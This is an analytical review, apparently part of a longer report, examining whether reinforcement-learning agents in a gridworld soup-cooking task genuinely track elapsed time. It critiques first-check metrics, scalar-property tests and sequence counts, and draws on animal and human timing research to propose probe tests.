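A popular explanation is an internal clock, with a pacemaker that emits pulses and an accumulator that counts them. Staddon and Higa (1999), in *Time and memory*, object that such a clock's errors don't match those of animals, whose responses spread out in proportion to the interval. Shapiro and Wearden, in *Reinforcement Learning and Time Perception*, point out that if a clock accumulates independent errors, its variance grows in proportion to the interval instead, so an interval four times as long has only twice the spread.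 They built an accumulator out of simulated neurons that avoids this problem only if each spike triggers one further spike on average, which takes fine tuning.

Shapiro and Wearden's model also learns when to respond, and it responds little early in the interval even though responding carries no penalty. A different node becomes active at each level of the accumulator, and learning sets how strongly each node triggers a response. This strength is both the model's prediction of future reward and its probability of responding, and discounting keeps it low while the food is far off. A policy-gradient agent, by contrast, only learns whether checking is better than the alternatives, and early in the interval it isn't. The starting point matters in Shapiro and Wearden's model too. It is silent by default, so they had to force it to respond in the first 50 trials, or it would never have begun.

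In *Interval Timing as an Emergent Learning Property*, Dragoi, Staddon and colleagues derive timing from the learning process itself, without a clock. They note that there is no independent evidence for a pacemaker, and one of their model's two assumptions is that responses vary and compete for selection. Like their model, the zero-advantage hypothesis doesn't need a goal of being on time, but it lacks the competition between responses. Pigeons often pace or flap their wings while they wait for food. If these activities are worth anything to the bird, an early peck has a negative advantage because it takes time away from them, so learning would remove it. The soup agent has nothing else worth doing, although an entropy bonus comes close to providing an alternative by giving wandering an artificial value.

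## What can the distribution of first checks show?

An episode in the soup kitchen produces a record of dozens of actions. To compare agents, researchers reduce each record to one number and look at how its mean and spread change with the target duration, D. The choice of number matters because some measures follow D closely even if the agent has learned nothing about it.

### Collection time

The step at which the agent takes out the soup is the simplest candidate, but it doesn't separate the constant checker from the patient agent. This step can never be less than D, so both agents lie on the same straight line when collection time is plotted against D.

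Collection time also gives a distorted measure of timing for an agent that does have an estimate. The agent in the earlier example aims for D with a standard deviation of 2 steps. Because all its early starts turn into collections at D, it would seem to be 0.8 steps late on average and more precise than it is, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 steps (own calculation).

A lower bound had a related effect in an experiment with people, which Wearden (1991) reanalysed in *Do Humans Possess an Internal Clock with Scalar Timing Properties?* Three experimenters, acting as their own subjects, tried to produce intervals of 0.5 to 32 seconds. In one condition, a light showed only whether they had exceeded the required minimum. Their mean times were above the minimum at most durations, which Wearden thought unsurprising because only times above it counted as correct.

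### Scoring the final run of checks

Pednekar and colleagues use the first-check time instead, which is the step at which the final unbroken run of checks begins. They number the steps by the oven's hidden timer, so the earliest possible check is at step 0. To score an episode:

1. Find the check that produced the soup.
2. Look at the step before it. If the agent also checked at that step, go back to it and repeat.
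3. Stop at step 0, or as soon as the previous step holds any other action.
4. Record the step you have reached, and ignore all earlier checks.

Here are three episodes with D = 6, scored by hand:

| Actions at steps 0 to 6 | First-check time |
| --- | --- |
| check, check, check, check, check, check, check | 0 |
| wait, wait, wait, wait, check, check, check | 4 |
| check, check, check, check, check, wait, check | 6 |

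The third agent wasted five checks and then happened to pause for one step. The rule discards all five checks, so the agent scores 6, the same as an agent that didn't check the oven until the soup was ready. The third agent differs from the constant checker in only one action, but their scores are at opposite ends of the scale.

The rule makes sense if the agent starts its final run because its estimate has reached D. Pednekar and colleagues gave this reasoning when they introduced the measure in 2025. On this view, a check that the agent breaks off is a false alarm, and the final run starts when the agent judges that D has arrived. But if the agent's checks have nothing to do with elapsed time, the start of the final run depends only on where D happens to fall among them.

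The rule also moves the scores of real timers towards D. An agent might never check before step 12 of 18 and then check on four steps out of five. Its behaviour changes at step 12, but its mean first-check time is 15.9 (own calculation), because most runs contain a gap and the rule counts only what comes after the last gap. The breakpoint that researchers use for animals, like the switch in Schneider's pigeons, allows for such gaps.

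Animal researchers have had a similar problem. In *Scalar properties in animal timing*, Lejeune and Wearden (2006) describe an earlier analysis in which they fitted bell curves to response rates and forced each curve to peak at the end of the fixed interval. They acknowledge that this effectively enforced accuracy, though they were somewhat reassured by how well the curves fitted. The first-check rule doesn't force scores to equal D, but it counts only runs that end in a successful check, and no check can succeed before D.

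### The scalar property

A first-check time near D in one kitchen could be a coincidence, so Pednekar and colleagues train agents on several target durations and compare the results with a regularity from human and animal timing, the scalar property. If someone is typically off by 1 second when timing 10 seconds, they should be off by about a minute when timing 10 minutes. For first-check times, this means that:

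- the mean grows in proportion to D;
- the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean;
- the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is the same at every D.

Gibbon (1977), in *Scalar Expectancy Theory and Weber's Law in Animal Timing*, used the word "scalar" because the distribution of estimates for a long interval is a stretched copy of the distribution for a short one. One of his examples came from pigeons that Peter Dews had trained on fixed intervals of up to 50 minutes. At any fraction of the interval, the birds responded at about the same fraction of their final rate whether the interval was short or long, so the curves nearly coincided when time was plotted as a fraction of the interval.

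Gibbon compared scalar timing with three alternatives by how the distribution of estimates changes when the interval, D, doubles. If the subject is only reacting to the start of the interval, the distribution stays the same. Under what he called absolute timing, the distribution moves later but keeps its width, so the coefficient of variation falls in proportion to 1/D. If the subject counts pulses that arrive at random, the errors are independent and the width grows with √D, so the coefficient of variation falls in proportion to 1/√D. Only scalar timing moves the distribution later and keeps the coefficient of variation constant.

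He also explained how an animal with an accurate estimate could start responding well before the food is due. In his theory, the animal's expectancy of food is some fixed amount H spread evenly over the time it thinks is left. If its estimate of the interval is x, expectancy is H/x at the start and H/(x − t) after t seconds. The animal begins to respond rapidly when expectancy has risen by a factor of b:

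x/(x − t) = b, which gives t = (1 − 1/b)x.

With b = 3, the agent starts checking two-thirds of the way through its estimated interval, x. The start time is x multiplied by a constant, so it has the same coefficient of variation as x. An agent that consistently starts at two-thirds of D can therefore have learned D just as well as one that starts at D.

*Scalar properties in human timing* (Wearden and Lejeune, 2007) distinguishes two properties, the accuracy of the mean and the scaling of the spread. Responding at a constant fraction of the target satisfies the accuracy requirement. Regressing the standard deviation on the mean and checking for a constant coefficient of variation both test the scaling of the spread. Chronocooked counts these two tests separately, so it has three regularities.

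### How much the regularities can tell

A mean first-check time that grows with D rules out constant checking, where the first check is always at time 0, and waiting for the same number of steps in every kitchen. It doesn't rule out agents whose final run starts near D by chance.

The spread of first checks is more informative, but regressing the standard deviation on the mean can be misleading. The scalar property requires the line to pass through zero, which a high correlation doesn't show. For example, if the standard deviation is 1 + 0.2 × mean, the line is straight, but the coefficient of variation falls from 0.45 at a mean of 4 to 0.24 at a mean of 24.

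The test for a constant coefficient of variation has a different weakness, which Wearden and Lejeune call a technical problem, because it treats the lack of a significant trend as evidence of constancy. With one data point for each of Chronocooked's six target durations, a trend would have to explain about two-thirds of the variation in the coefficient to be significant at the 5 per cent level (own calculation), so a weaker trend would be mistaken for constancy. Pednekar and colleagues make the same point about most of their comparisons with humans, which can show that agents differ from people but can't confirm that they are alike.

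A wide range of durations helps. Lejeune and Wearden write that data from closely spaced durations are necessarily ambiguous, because they can reveal only gross deviations. They cite an animal study in which the coefficient of variation stayed near 0.38 from 5 to 80 seconds, a 16-fold range. Chronocooked's fixed-interval task covers a sixfold range, from 4 to 24 steps, and the 2025 study covered only 7 to 10.

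Pooled data can also misrepresent the spread of each individual's timing. In the experiment with three experimenters, the pooled coefficient of variation stayed between 0.14 and 0.16 over a 64-fold range of durations. But Wearden reports that one person's values rose markedly, another's fell and then rose, and only the third person's stayed roughly constant. In Chronocooked, each model is a set of four separately trained networks that start from eight to twelve positions on the grid. Pooling their results mixes differences between networks and routes with each agent's timing error. If an agent always takes its network's most probable action during testing, it behaves identically every time it starts from a given position, so the spread contains no timing noise.

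Even a constant coefficient of variation for a single agent would not show that it had learned a target. *Signal neutrality, scalar property, and collapsing boundaries* describes a learning agent that made decisions about a noisy signal and had no duration to estimate. As the signal became clearer, the agent's average response time dropped from 4.6 seconds to 370 milliseconds, but the coefficient of variation barely changed. Waiting for a random event that is equally likely at every moment also gives a constant coefficient of variation, which is 1 however long the average wait.

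Failing these tests is weak evidence against timing. People show the scalar property even in tasks that don't ask them to judge a duration, so it is fair to look for it in the soup task. Piras and Coull (2011), in *Implicit, Predictive Timing Draws upon the Same Scalar Representation of Time*, found it both when people judged intervals explicitly and when predictable intervals helped them react faster to a target. But Gibbon notes that human timing of intervals below about half a second has a constant spread, as in absolute timing. Wearden and Lejeune describe an observer who completed 260 sessions of 300 trials each. His spread was scalar for the first five sessions, but with further practice it began to grow in jumps as the intervals got longer. Agents with 900,000 steps of practice on one duration might well depart from the usual human pattern too.

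### Agents that follow D without estimating it

An agent that does no timing might stand beside the oven and check with probability p at every step, regardless of what it did before. The results below are this report's own calculations of these measures for such an agent.

With probability p, the agent happens to check at step D and gets the soup. Its final run then includes any checks just before D. The chance that this run extends at least b steps back is p^b, so it extends p/(1 − p) steps back on average. If the agent doesn't check at step D, its final run is the single check that eventually succeeds. Averaged over all episodes, the wait for that check adds (1 − p)/p steps. Together this gives

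mean first-check time = D + (1 − p)/p − p²/(1 − p).

The formula ignores the fact that a run cannot begin before step 0, which hardly matters unless D is short or p is close to 1. The variance is

(1 − p)(2 − p)/p² + p²(1 + p)/(1 − p)² − [(1 − p)/p − p²/(1 − p)]².

Neither the variance nor the distance between the mean and D depends on D. When D is long enough for the limit at zero not to matter, the mean at p = 0.5 is D + 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 2.1 steps. Gibbon called this pattern absolute timing, and here an agent with no memory produces it. At p = 0.57, the mean equals D, so a test of whether the agent's mean first-check time differs from D would find no difference.

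Pednekar and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between mean first-check time and D in their larger recurrent agents, and took this as support for using first-check time as a measure of elapsed time. But a coin-flipping agent would show the same linear relationship, with a slope of exactly 1, so the result can't establish that these agents were timing, only that they weren't checking constantly.

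A change in p can also look like a change in timing. If p falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the mean first-check time rises by about 1.5 steps. Checking less often could therefore explain why the agents with the number game made their first checks later, and we can't distinguish this from a change in timing using the mean alone.

As p approaches 1, the limit at step 0 starts to matter and the imitation gets better. At p = 0.9, the random checker produces these values at Chronocooked's target durations:

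| D | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.39 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 1.14 |
| 9 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.76 |
| 18 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 0.57 |
| 24 | 16.7 | 7.5 | 0.45 |

A straight line fits the means almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), and another fits the standard deviations against the means nearly as well (R² = 0.95). An agent that checks on nine steps out of ten and remembers nothing would therefore seem to satisfy two of the three regularities. It fails only on the coefficient of variation, which falls to a third of its initial value. The coefficient's size is also suspicious, since Wearden gives typical values of 0.20 to 0.30 for animals on tasks where they have to space out their responses, and 0.10 to 0.16 for people who time without counting.

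An agent could easily end up in this state if training stopped early, but Chronocooked's feedforward agents, which checked almost from the start, were not in it.

A small spread around D rules out the random checker. Away from the limit at zero, a random checker's standard deviation is smallest at p = 0.5, so an agent with a mean near 24 and a standard deviation of 1 step at D = 24 cannot be checking at random.

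The agent might still be checking at regular intervals. An agent that checks every second step never checks twice in a row, so its first-check time is always its collection time, which is D or D + 1. If both are equally likely, the mean is D + 0.5 and the standard deviation is half a step. An agent whose network can only tell odd steps from even ones could check at every even-numbered step. On Chronocooked's six target durations, its first-check times would be 4, 6, 10, 12, 18 and 24, which are exactly right for five durations and one step late for the other, with no spread.

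With a gap of k steps between checks, the first-check time lies between D and D + k − 1. If every position in the cycle is equally likely, the mean is D + (k − 1)/2 and the standard deviation is √((k² − 1)/12), which is 1.4 steps for k = 5. An agent can therefore easily produce very precise first-check times close to D without an estimate.

### Runs that begin well before D

Early starts are harder to imitate if they scale with D. Regular single checks never produce them. An agent that checks in bursts can start its final run before D, but by no more than the length of a burst. If bursts last three steps, the final run begins at most two steps early, whether D is 6 or 60.

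A random checker starts its final run six or more steps before D in 0.8 per cent of episodes at p = 0.5 and in 48 per cent at p = 0.9. At p = 0.9, its average head start levels off at 8 steps for long target durations, whereas the head start would keep growing with D if the run began at two-thirds of D.

Researchers train a separate agent for each target duration, so each agent could end up with its own probability p of skipping a check, and together the agents could appear to track elapsed time when none of them does. If p were 0.79 at D = 6, 0.85 at D = 12 and 0.91 at D = 24, the mean first-check time would be two-thirds of D in all three kitchens. The coefficient of variation would fall only from 0.66 to 0.49 (own calculation), which might look constant with so few data points.

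Training is unlikely to produce this set of agents. A feedforward agent's updates average over steps, and the one step at which checking is rewarded is a smaller share of them when D is longer. So agents whose soup takes longer should, if anything, end up with a lower p.

The shape of the distribution would also help distinguish random checkers from agents that time their start. A random checker's first check is equally likely to come at step D or D + 1, each with probability p(1 − p). Earlier and later times are steadily less likely, except for a second peak at step 0 from episodes in which the agent never skipped a check. An agent that times its start has a peak at two-thirds of D, where the random checker's distribution is still rising. Because two distributions can differ this much and still have the same mean and standard deviation, researchers should publish the histogram.

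### Reporting every check

All of these difficulties come from reducing an episode to the start of its last run. Reporting every failed check and the step at which it happened resolves them.

The number of failed checks alone isn't enough to tell a timer from a random checker. With D = 18, a timer that checks at every step from step 12 makes 6 failed checks. A random checker with p = 1/3 also makes 6 on average, and the two totals stay equal at every D if the timer always starts at two-thirds of D. But the timer's checks all fall in the last third of the interval, while the random checker's are spread over the whole interval.

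Researchers can plot the probability of a check at each elapsed step t by dividing the number of episodes in which the agent checked at t by the number in which it was next to the oven at t. No episodes drop out before D, because the agent cannot collect the soup until then. The curve is flat at p for the random checker, while for a timer it starts low and rises, and it rises later when D is longer. If the timer is scalar, the curves for different target durations should coincide when plotted against t/D, as they did for the pigeons.

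The average can still hide the pattern in single episodes. If half the agents check on even steps and half on odd ones, their average is a flat line at 0.5. A gradual rise can likewise come from averaging over abrupt switches that happen at different times, as with Schneider's pigeons. The individual sequences show which pattern occurred in each case, and they take up little space.

It is also useful to measure the time of the very first check, including checks that the agent breaks off, alongside the first-check time. For a random checker, it averages (1 − p)/p steps at every D, or 1 step at p = 0.5, while the first-check time follows D. But one stray check can make a good timer look impatient. Animal researchers also measure this time, as the pause after each reward. Lejeune and Wearden report that the pause lengthens with the interval in virtually all studies, though usually less than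 proportionally, while breakpoints grow more nearly in proportion.

An agent can also start early or on time by repeating a fixed sequence of movements, and the spread of its start times depends on how faithfully it repeats the sequence. In a grid where each move takes exactly one step, a perfectly repeated sequence of 16 moves always ends at step 16. If the movements vary in duration independently, their errors partly cancel. Wearden simulated people counting seconds, with a coefficient of variation of 0.14 for each counted second. The simulated totals were accurate on average and became relatively more precise as the interval grew. In theory, the coefficient of variation after n counts is 0.14/√n, which is 0.10 for 2 seconds and 0.025 for 32 (own calculation).

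The table gives the predictions for each strategy when D is long enough that the limit at step 0 doesn't matter. The predictions for regular polling hold if every position in the cycle is equally likely, and those for the movement sequence hold if the agent has learned a sequence of suitable length for each D.

| Strategy | Mean first-check time | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation as D grows | Probability of a check before D |
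| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant checking | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 1 at every step |
| Random checking with probability p | D + (1 − p)/p − p²/(1 − p) | Same at every D; at least 2.1 steps | Falls as D grows | p at every step |
| Regular polling, every k steps | D + (k − 1)/2 | √((k² − 1)/12) at every D | Falls as D grows | 1/k on average; 0 or 1 at each step of a single episode |
| Movement sequence | Length of the sequence | 0 if repeated exactly; grows with √D if its parts vary independently | 0, or falls with 1/√D | 0 until the sequence ends, then 1 |
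| Noisy timer | A fixed fraction of D, or D itself | Proportional to D if scalar; grows with √D if it counts random pulses | Constant if scalar; falls with 1/√D if it counts random pulses | Low at first, then rising; the rise comes later when D is longer |

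## Does the agent keep time in its network or in its movements?

An agent that starts checking near D could be using its memory state to track elapsed time, or it could be walking a route that takes about the right number of steps. Chronocooked calls timing "embodied" if it relies on a fixed sequence of movements and "implicit" if it doesn't need one. It tries to distinguish the two by counting the different action sequences an agent goes through while the soup cooks.

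### Gaze as a clock

Deverett and colleagues found a clear case of embodied timing in an experiment that rewarded accuracy. Their agents looked at a simulated screen, and their only actions were small eye movements. In each trial, the agent fixed its gaze on a cross in the centre, then saw a red flash at the start of an interval and a yellow flash at its end. After the yellow flash, it had to let the same amount of time pass before moving its gaze onto a target. The intervals ranged from 10 to 100 frames, or 0.17 to 1.67 seconds, and changed at random from trial to trial, so the agent could not rely on an answer stored in its weights, as it can when D is fixed.

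The recurrent agents learned to reproduce the intervals almost perfectly, and they also reproduced intervals they had not been trained on. The feedforward agents learned the task more slowly. Their intervals varied more, they made the shortest ones too long and the longest ones too short, and they did worse on new intervals.

Surprisingly, an agent without memory can do this. Deverett and colleagues found that it used its gaze to keep time. After the red flash, its gaze followed much the same path in every trial. At the yellow flash, it left this path and followed another stereotyped one to the target. The agent could see from the current frame where it was looking, and this position showed how far along the path its gaze was, so it didn't have to remember how much time had passed.

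The recurrent agents kept their gaze close to the cross while they measured the interval. They then moved it steadily towards the target and arrived on time, so they also had a regular movement, at least in the second half of the trial. But their memory state probably determined the speed of that movement, because their gaze had hardly moved during the interval.

When Deverett and colleagues computed the training updates over chunks of 10 steps instead of 100, the feedforward agents did much worse and the recurrent agents did not. This result also fits the account, because a gaze clock depends on early movements that are rewarded only much later, whereas an agent with a usable memory state mainly has to learn when to make the last movement.

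A movement clock can even make errors that resemble an animal's. The spread of the feedforward agents' intervals grew with the interval to the power 0.7, which is between 0.5, the value for independent errors, and 1, the value for scalar timing. A reviewer of Deverett and colleagues' paper had suspected an exponent below 1. The same reviewer proposed a control in which the agent must hold its gaze near the cross until the yellow flash.

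### Rats on a treadmill

Rats have found a similar solution. In one experiment, they moved freely on a motorized treadmill and could get a reward by approaching it after a fixed interval. Most of them learned by trial and error to start at the front, let the belt carry them to the back, and then run forward again.

This works because the belt carries the rat to the back in a predictable time. At 10 centimetres a second, a 60-centimetre ride would take 6 seconds (invented figures), and running forward would add a little more time. The rat only needs to know that it has reached the back, not that 6 seconds have passed.

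The experimenters then trained other rats under conditions that made the routine difficult or useless. They changed the waiting time or the speed of the belt, made the speed unreliable, or interfered with the start of the routine. These rats never became as accurate. Rats that had mastered the original task also became less accurate on trials where they departed from their routine. The experimenters concluded that timing, at least in animals, may be fundamentally embodied.

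The results show that the routine improved timing and make it unlikely that the rats had an equally good internal clock in reserve, but the rats may still have had a rough internal estimate. A rat with a rough internal clock would use the belt if the belt was more precise, and its timing would get worse without it. An unpredictable belt may also make the task harder because the rat has to deal with the belt while it waits.

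### How much time fits into a small grid

Pednekar and colleagues write in Chronocooked's discussion that the feedforward agents relied on embodied timing in the soup task. This is hard to reconcile with their results. Those agents' mean first-check time was below 1 step at every target duration, including 24, so they weren't using their movements or anything else to time the wait.

A feedforward agent that always takes its most probable action also cannot delay checking for 18 or 24 steps in this kitchen. While the oven is on, only the agent's own position changes in its observation, so it always takes the same action on a given square. If it waits or returns to a square it has already visited, it repeats the same behavior forever. It can therefore pass through each square only once before it starts checking. A five-by-three grid with three counters has at most 12 free squares, which allows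 at most 11 moves (own calculation).

The screen in the 2019 experiment had many more positions, enough for a path lasting 100 frames. This may largely explain why feedforward agents could keep time there but not in the kitchen. Pednekar and colleagues instead attribute the earlier success to temporal-difference learning, which passes credit for a reward back to earlier steps during training. But that credit helps only if the agent can tell those steps apart, which it could do on the screen from the position of its gaze.

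A feedforward agent that samples its actions from their probabilities can leave a loop and stay away from the oven for longer, but its delay would then vary a lot between episodes. A recurrent agent is not subject to the limit, because its memory state can differ between two visits to the same square.

### Counting action sequences

In Chronocooked, Pednekar and colleagues record the actions each trained network takes between the start of cooking and the collection of the soup, once for each starting position. They count the different action lists for each network, then average this count over the networks. Most of the fixed-interval results use 12 starting positions per network, so the count can run from 1 to 12.

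A count close to 1 suggests that the agent uses a fixed sequence to measure time, and a high count suggests implicit timekeeping. The recurrent agents with 125 or 256 memory units had high counts at all target durations and started checking late. LSTM agents generally had higher counts than CTRNN agents, and feedforward agents had low counts.

The trouble is that very different agents get the same count. The table gives the expected count for six imaginary agents with D = 18 and 12 starting positions (own calculation):

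| What the agent does | Where it keeps the time | Expected count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks at every step | Nowhere | 1 |
| Stands still and checks at step 18 | Memory state | 1 |
| Repeats a fixed route of 18 moves | Movements | 1 |
| Repeats that route, with a random wrong action on 5 per cent of steps | Movements | About 8 |
| Stands by the oven and checks at random on half of the steps | Nowhere | 12 |
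| Wanders at random and returns when the soup is due | Memory state | About 12 |

At the low end, the count works poorly for the agent that stands still. This agent's observation never changes, so it can only use its memory state to decide when to check. That makes it about as pure an example of an internal clock as is possible in the kitchen, but the count classes it as embodied because it does the same thing from every starting position.

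At the high end, random mistakes inflate the count. An agent that follows a route but occasionally errs produces a new sequence with almost every mistake, even if it then continues along the route. Longer intervals leave more room for mistakes, so with the same 5 per cent error rate, the expected count rises from about 3 at D = 4 to about 8 at D = 18. The agent would therefore seem to shift from embodied to implicit timing as D grows.

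The random checker is more worrying, because its mean first-check time follows D and it also has the highest possible count. Late first checks and a high count, even together, therefore don't establish that an agent is timing. The spread of the first checks helps in some cases. For the LSTM agents with 125 units, the standard deviation was 0.53 steps at D = 4, which is far too small for random checking. At D = 24 it was 2.72 steps around a mean of 22.75, but an agent that checked at random on about 70 per cent of steps would produce nearly the same two numbers (own calculation).

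The starting positions also affect the two kinds of network differently. To cook anything, the agent must first fetch an onion, so its routes from different starting points soon merge. A feedforward agent that always takes its most probable action does the same thing every time it fills the oven from a given square. A recurrent agent's memory state can still contain traces of how it got there, so its sequences may differ for reasons unrelated to time. I'd expect recurrent agents to have higher counts than feedforward ones even if neither kind timed anything.

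Pednekar and colleagues also count distinct sequences in the exact-timer task, where the agent must take the soup out at precisely the right step. Two runs of the LSTM with 8 memory units reached the stage with five different durations, which was further than the larger LSTMs got, and this small LSTM had fewer distinct sequences. They suggest that a fixed routine might be better suited to exact timing, but call the observation preliminary because it rests on two runs. The idea is plausible because a routine accumulates no error in a grid. However, an agent with a precise internal clock can also have a low count, as the agent that stands still shows.

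A better analysis of the same records would examine the occasional episodes in which an agent departs from its usual route. If a two-step detour delays the first check by two steps, the agent was probably using its route to keep time. If it cuts the route short and still checks at the usual moment, it was probably keeping time some other way.

### Does a movement clock count?

A cook might know that the pasta is done by the time she has laid the table. She has learned something about how long pasta takes, because she would choose a longer chore for potatoes. But she hasn't kept track of the time herself, so if a phone call interrupts her, the pasta will overcook.

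The same is true of an agent with a movement clock. Its weights contain a route whose length suits D, so it has learned about the duration without being rewarded for doing so, provided that agents trained on longer durations learn longer routes. An agent that loops past the oven every six steps regardless of D is only polling. But the elapsed time is in the agent's location. If an internal time estimate has to be information that the network carries, the agent doesn't have one, because its estimate is partly outside the network.

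I think whether an agent keeps time in its network or in its movements matters for predicting what it can do. An agent that keeps time by its movements can't wait in a different place or do another job in the meantime without learning a new routine, while one with an internal clock might be able to. Some would say the distinction doesn't matter, because the agent's position is as much a part of it as its memory state, and both kinds of clock lead to the same checks in an undisturbed kitchen.

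Animal researchers have argued about this for decades. Deverett and colleagues connect the gaze clock to the behavioural theory of timing, which Peter Killeen and Gregor Fetterman proposed in 1988. In this theory, pulses move the animal through a series of behavioural states, each with its own typical activities, and the animal judges the time by the state it is in. The pulses come faster when food comes more often.

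This last assumption lets the theory explain the scalar property, which counting random pulses at a fixed rate cannot do. If the pulse rate falls in proportion to the length of the interval, the number of pulses stays the same, and so does the coefficient of variation. With 25 pulses, the coefficient is 1/√25 = 0.2 for both ten seconds and ten minutes (own calculation). The animal stretches its routine without adding to it, whereas an agent in a grid can only stretch its routine by inserting extra steps.

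The behavioural theory fits the treadmill rats well and explains why animals so often do the same things while they wait. Deverett and colleagues cite another experiment in which rats filled an interval with highly stereotyped movements. De Kock, Gladhill and colleagues review more recent work in *How movements shape the perception of time*, with the related conclusion that movement informs and shapes the perception of time as well as resulting from it.

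The best argument for an internal clock is that timing is possible without a routine. In Gibbon's theory, the animal compares elapsed time with a remembered interval, whatever it is doing meanwhile, so one learned duration could guide many different responses. The animal might then develop a stereotyped routine because it has to wait, without using the routine to measure the wait. *Tracking time in the brain* (McGovern Institute, 2021) describes primate research that suggests an internal clock whose speed depends on past experience. The recurrent agents in the gaze task are an artificial example of timing without a routine, since they measured intervals while barely moving.

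Internal timing can work without a central clock. According to MIT News, MIT researchers found evidence that the neurons responsible for an action can also time it, by stretching or compressing their activity to fit the interval. Such a mechanism is inside the brain, but because it belongs to one action, it shares some of the inflexibility of a movement clock.

The two camps mostly disagree about what happens when movement no longer tracks elapsed time. Stereotyped behaviour in an undisturbed animal is compatible with both views, and so is a low sequence count in an agent.

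### Time in the network's activity

Researchers can also look inside an artificial agent's network. Deverett and colleagues summarized the activity of the 128 memory units in the recurrent agents from the 2019 experiment by its first principal component, the single pattern that captures the most variation. This value rose steadily between the two flashes and then fell, returning to its starting level after an equal amount of time. It rose higher during longer intervals, so it took longer to come down. A counter would behave this way, and the pattern also resembles recordings from the parietal cortex of monkeys.

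But the agents may not have needed to learn such a counter. Deverett and colleagues also trained agents whose LSTM kept its initial random weights, so training could change only the layers before and after it. These agents learned the task just as well. Even a random LSTM changes its state from frame to frame in a repeatable way, and the later layers can learn which states should lead to which actions. So a network can contain information about elapsed time before any training.

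Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*. Their agents watched a video frame by frame and had to mark every second, third, fourth or fifth frame. A correct mark earned +1, and a wrong or missed mark earned −1. In the agent that marked every fourth frame, most of the memory units oscillated with a period of four frames. The units with the strongest influence on the decision to mark an interval had the largest oscillations.

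When a red frame signalled the start of the task partway through the video, these strong oscillations appeared only after the signal. That links them to the task but doesn't show that the agent uses them to keep time. An agent that acts every four frames must have some network activity that repeats every four frames to produce those actions. The oscillation may be how the agent keeps time, or it may result from preparing each marking decision.

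The more convincing evidence is behavioural. When Pednekar and colleagues showed the trained agent a blank video, it earned the maximum reward of 5 per episode. Nothing on the screen changed, and the agent had no body to move, since both of its actions only brought up the next frame. The network must therefore have kept the time. With random frames, the agent still averaged 4.35. But agents trained from the start on blank or random videos failed to learn, so changing but coherent images seem to have helped the agent learn to keep time.

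This agent had to be accurate to earn anything, and its longest interval was five steps. The evidence is less clear for agents that cook soup. In the 2025 study with the number game, Pednekar and colleagues found complicated oscillations in the LSTM that restarted after each delivery. At target durations of 7 and 10, some frequencies in the agents without the number game matched the target, but the researchers saw no clear evidence of a timer. They suggest this may be because timing was only one part of the task and earned no immediate reward. They did not analyse the networks' activity in Chronocooked, and they list this as a limitation of the study.

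### Information that the agent may not use

Like the impatient cook, an agent may have the elapsed time in its memory state without using it to decide when to check.

A simple model shows how this is possible. Let the memory state at step t be a list of numbers h(t) = h₀ + tu, so that it moves by the same amount u at every step. An observer who knows h₀ and u can recover the time exactly:

t = u·(h(t) − h₀)/|u|².

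The agent chooses its action from weighted sums of the same numbers. If w is the list of weights for one action, its score is w·h₀ + t(w·u). When w·u is zero for every action, the scores are the same at every step, and so are the probabilities of checking. The time is in the network, but the part that chooses actions ignores it. (Real agents have another layer between the memory and the action, which complicates the condition but not the principle.)

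Training on the soup task can make the network track elapsed time even if the agent doesn't use this information to choose its actions. The critic has to predict the discounted return, which should rise as the soup gets closer to being ready. For an agent that checks constantly with D = 18, the correct prediction rises by about 20 per cent during cooking (own calculation). In Chronocooked's recurrent agents, the critic shares one memory layer with the part that chooses actions, so training the critic can make that layer track time even if the agent checks at every step. A decoder, a model trained to predict the time from the network's activity, would succeed with such an agent.

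Neuroscientists have a similar problem with time cells, which are active at particular moments of an interval. These cells may contribute to behaviour or only carry information about time. *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception* (Huang, Lin and Richards, 2022) examined this question in deep reinforcement learning agents and found the decoupling its title describes. Lin (2023), summarizing the group's later *Scientific Reports* paper, writes that the agents reproduced a result from rats, whose coding of time was also dissociated from their perception of it.

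Lin adds that in agents that move freely, time cells also encode space. If an agent always follows the same route, as it might when it keeps time by moving, its position is correlated with elapsed time, so a unit that responds to one square will seem to respond to one moment. Deverett and colleagues found interval information even in the hidden units of their feedforward agents, which have no memory and could only have got it from the current image. A decoder has to tell apart different times at which the agent is in the same place, or it may only be reading the agent's position.

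Running the same decoder on the network before training would also help. If it works nearly as well there, as the random LSTM suggests it might, finding time in the trained network is weak evidence of what the agent has learned.

To find out whether the agent uses the information, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the checks. They can switch off the units that seem to encode time, but if the agent then stops checking on time, it may have lost its time estimate, or the damage may have disrupted its behaviour in general.

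Moving the clock forward would be a more specific test. Suppose an agent with D = 18 usually starts checking at step 15. Researchers could record its memory state at step 12 of one episode and insert it at step 4 of another, with the agent on the same square both times and its weights frozen. If the memory state is the clock, the agent should start checking eight steps early, at step 7. If it judges the time only by its position, it should still start at step 15. As a control, researchers could insert a state from step 4 of a different episode. This should change nothing, which would show that the swap itself doesn't disrupt the agent's timing.

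The inserted state would bring the rest of the memory with it, including the agent's place in any routine that the memory controls, so an agent that remembers being on the twelfth move would also jump ahead. Researchers could look for such a jump in the agent's movements after the swap, or they could change only the part of the state that tracks time, which in the simple model means adding 8u. If the checks then come eight steps early and the agent otherwise behaves as before, its network contains an estimate of elapsed time and its checks depend on that estimate. If only the critic's prediction changes, the network contains the estimate but the agent doesn't use it to decide when to check.

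## Which further tests separate timing from its imitations?

The same record of checks can fit several strategies. At D = 24, for example, the first-check times of the LSTM agents with 125 memory units could come from timing or from random checking. Researchers can tell the two apart by secretly changing the kitchen and watching what a frozen agent does, meaning one whose weights no longer change because training is over. They can run thousands of these probe trials because the agent learns nothing from them. Animals do learn from probe trials, so experimenters have to mix them sparingly among ordinary ones.

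### Soup that is ready at once

The simplest test, proposed here, is to make the soup ready as soon as the onion goes in, without any visible sign, and record when the agent takes it. Suppose the agent trained with D = 18, and count its first chance to check as step 1. A constant checker takes the soup at step 1. A coin-flip checker, which checks on half of all steps at random, takes it at step 2 on average. An agent that checks every six steps takes it by step 6. An agent that times the wait, and usually starts checking at step 15, leaves the soup in the oven until then.

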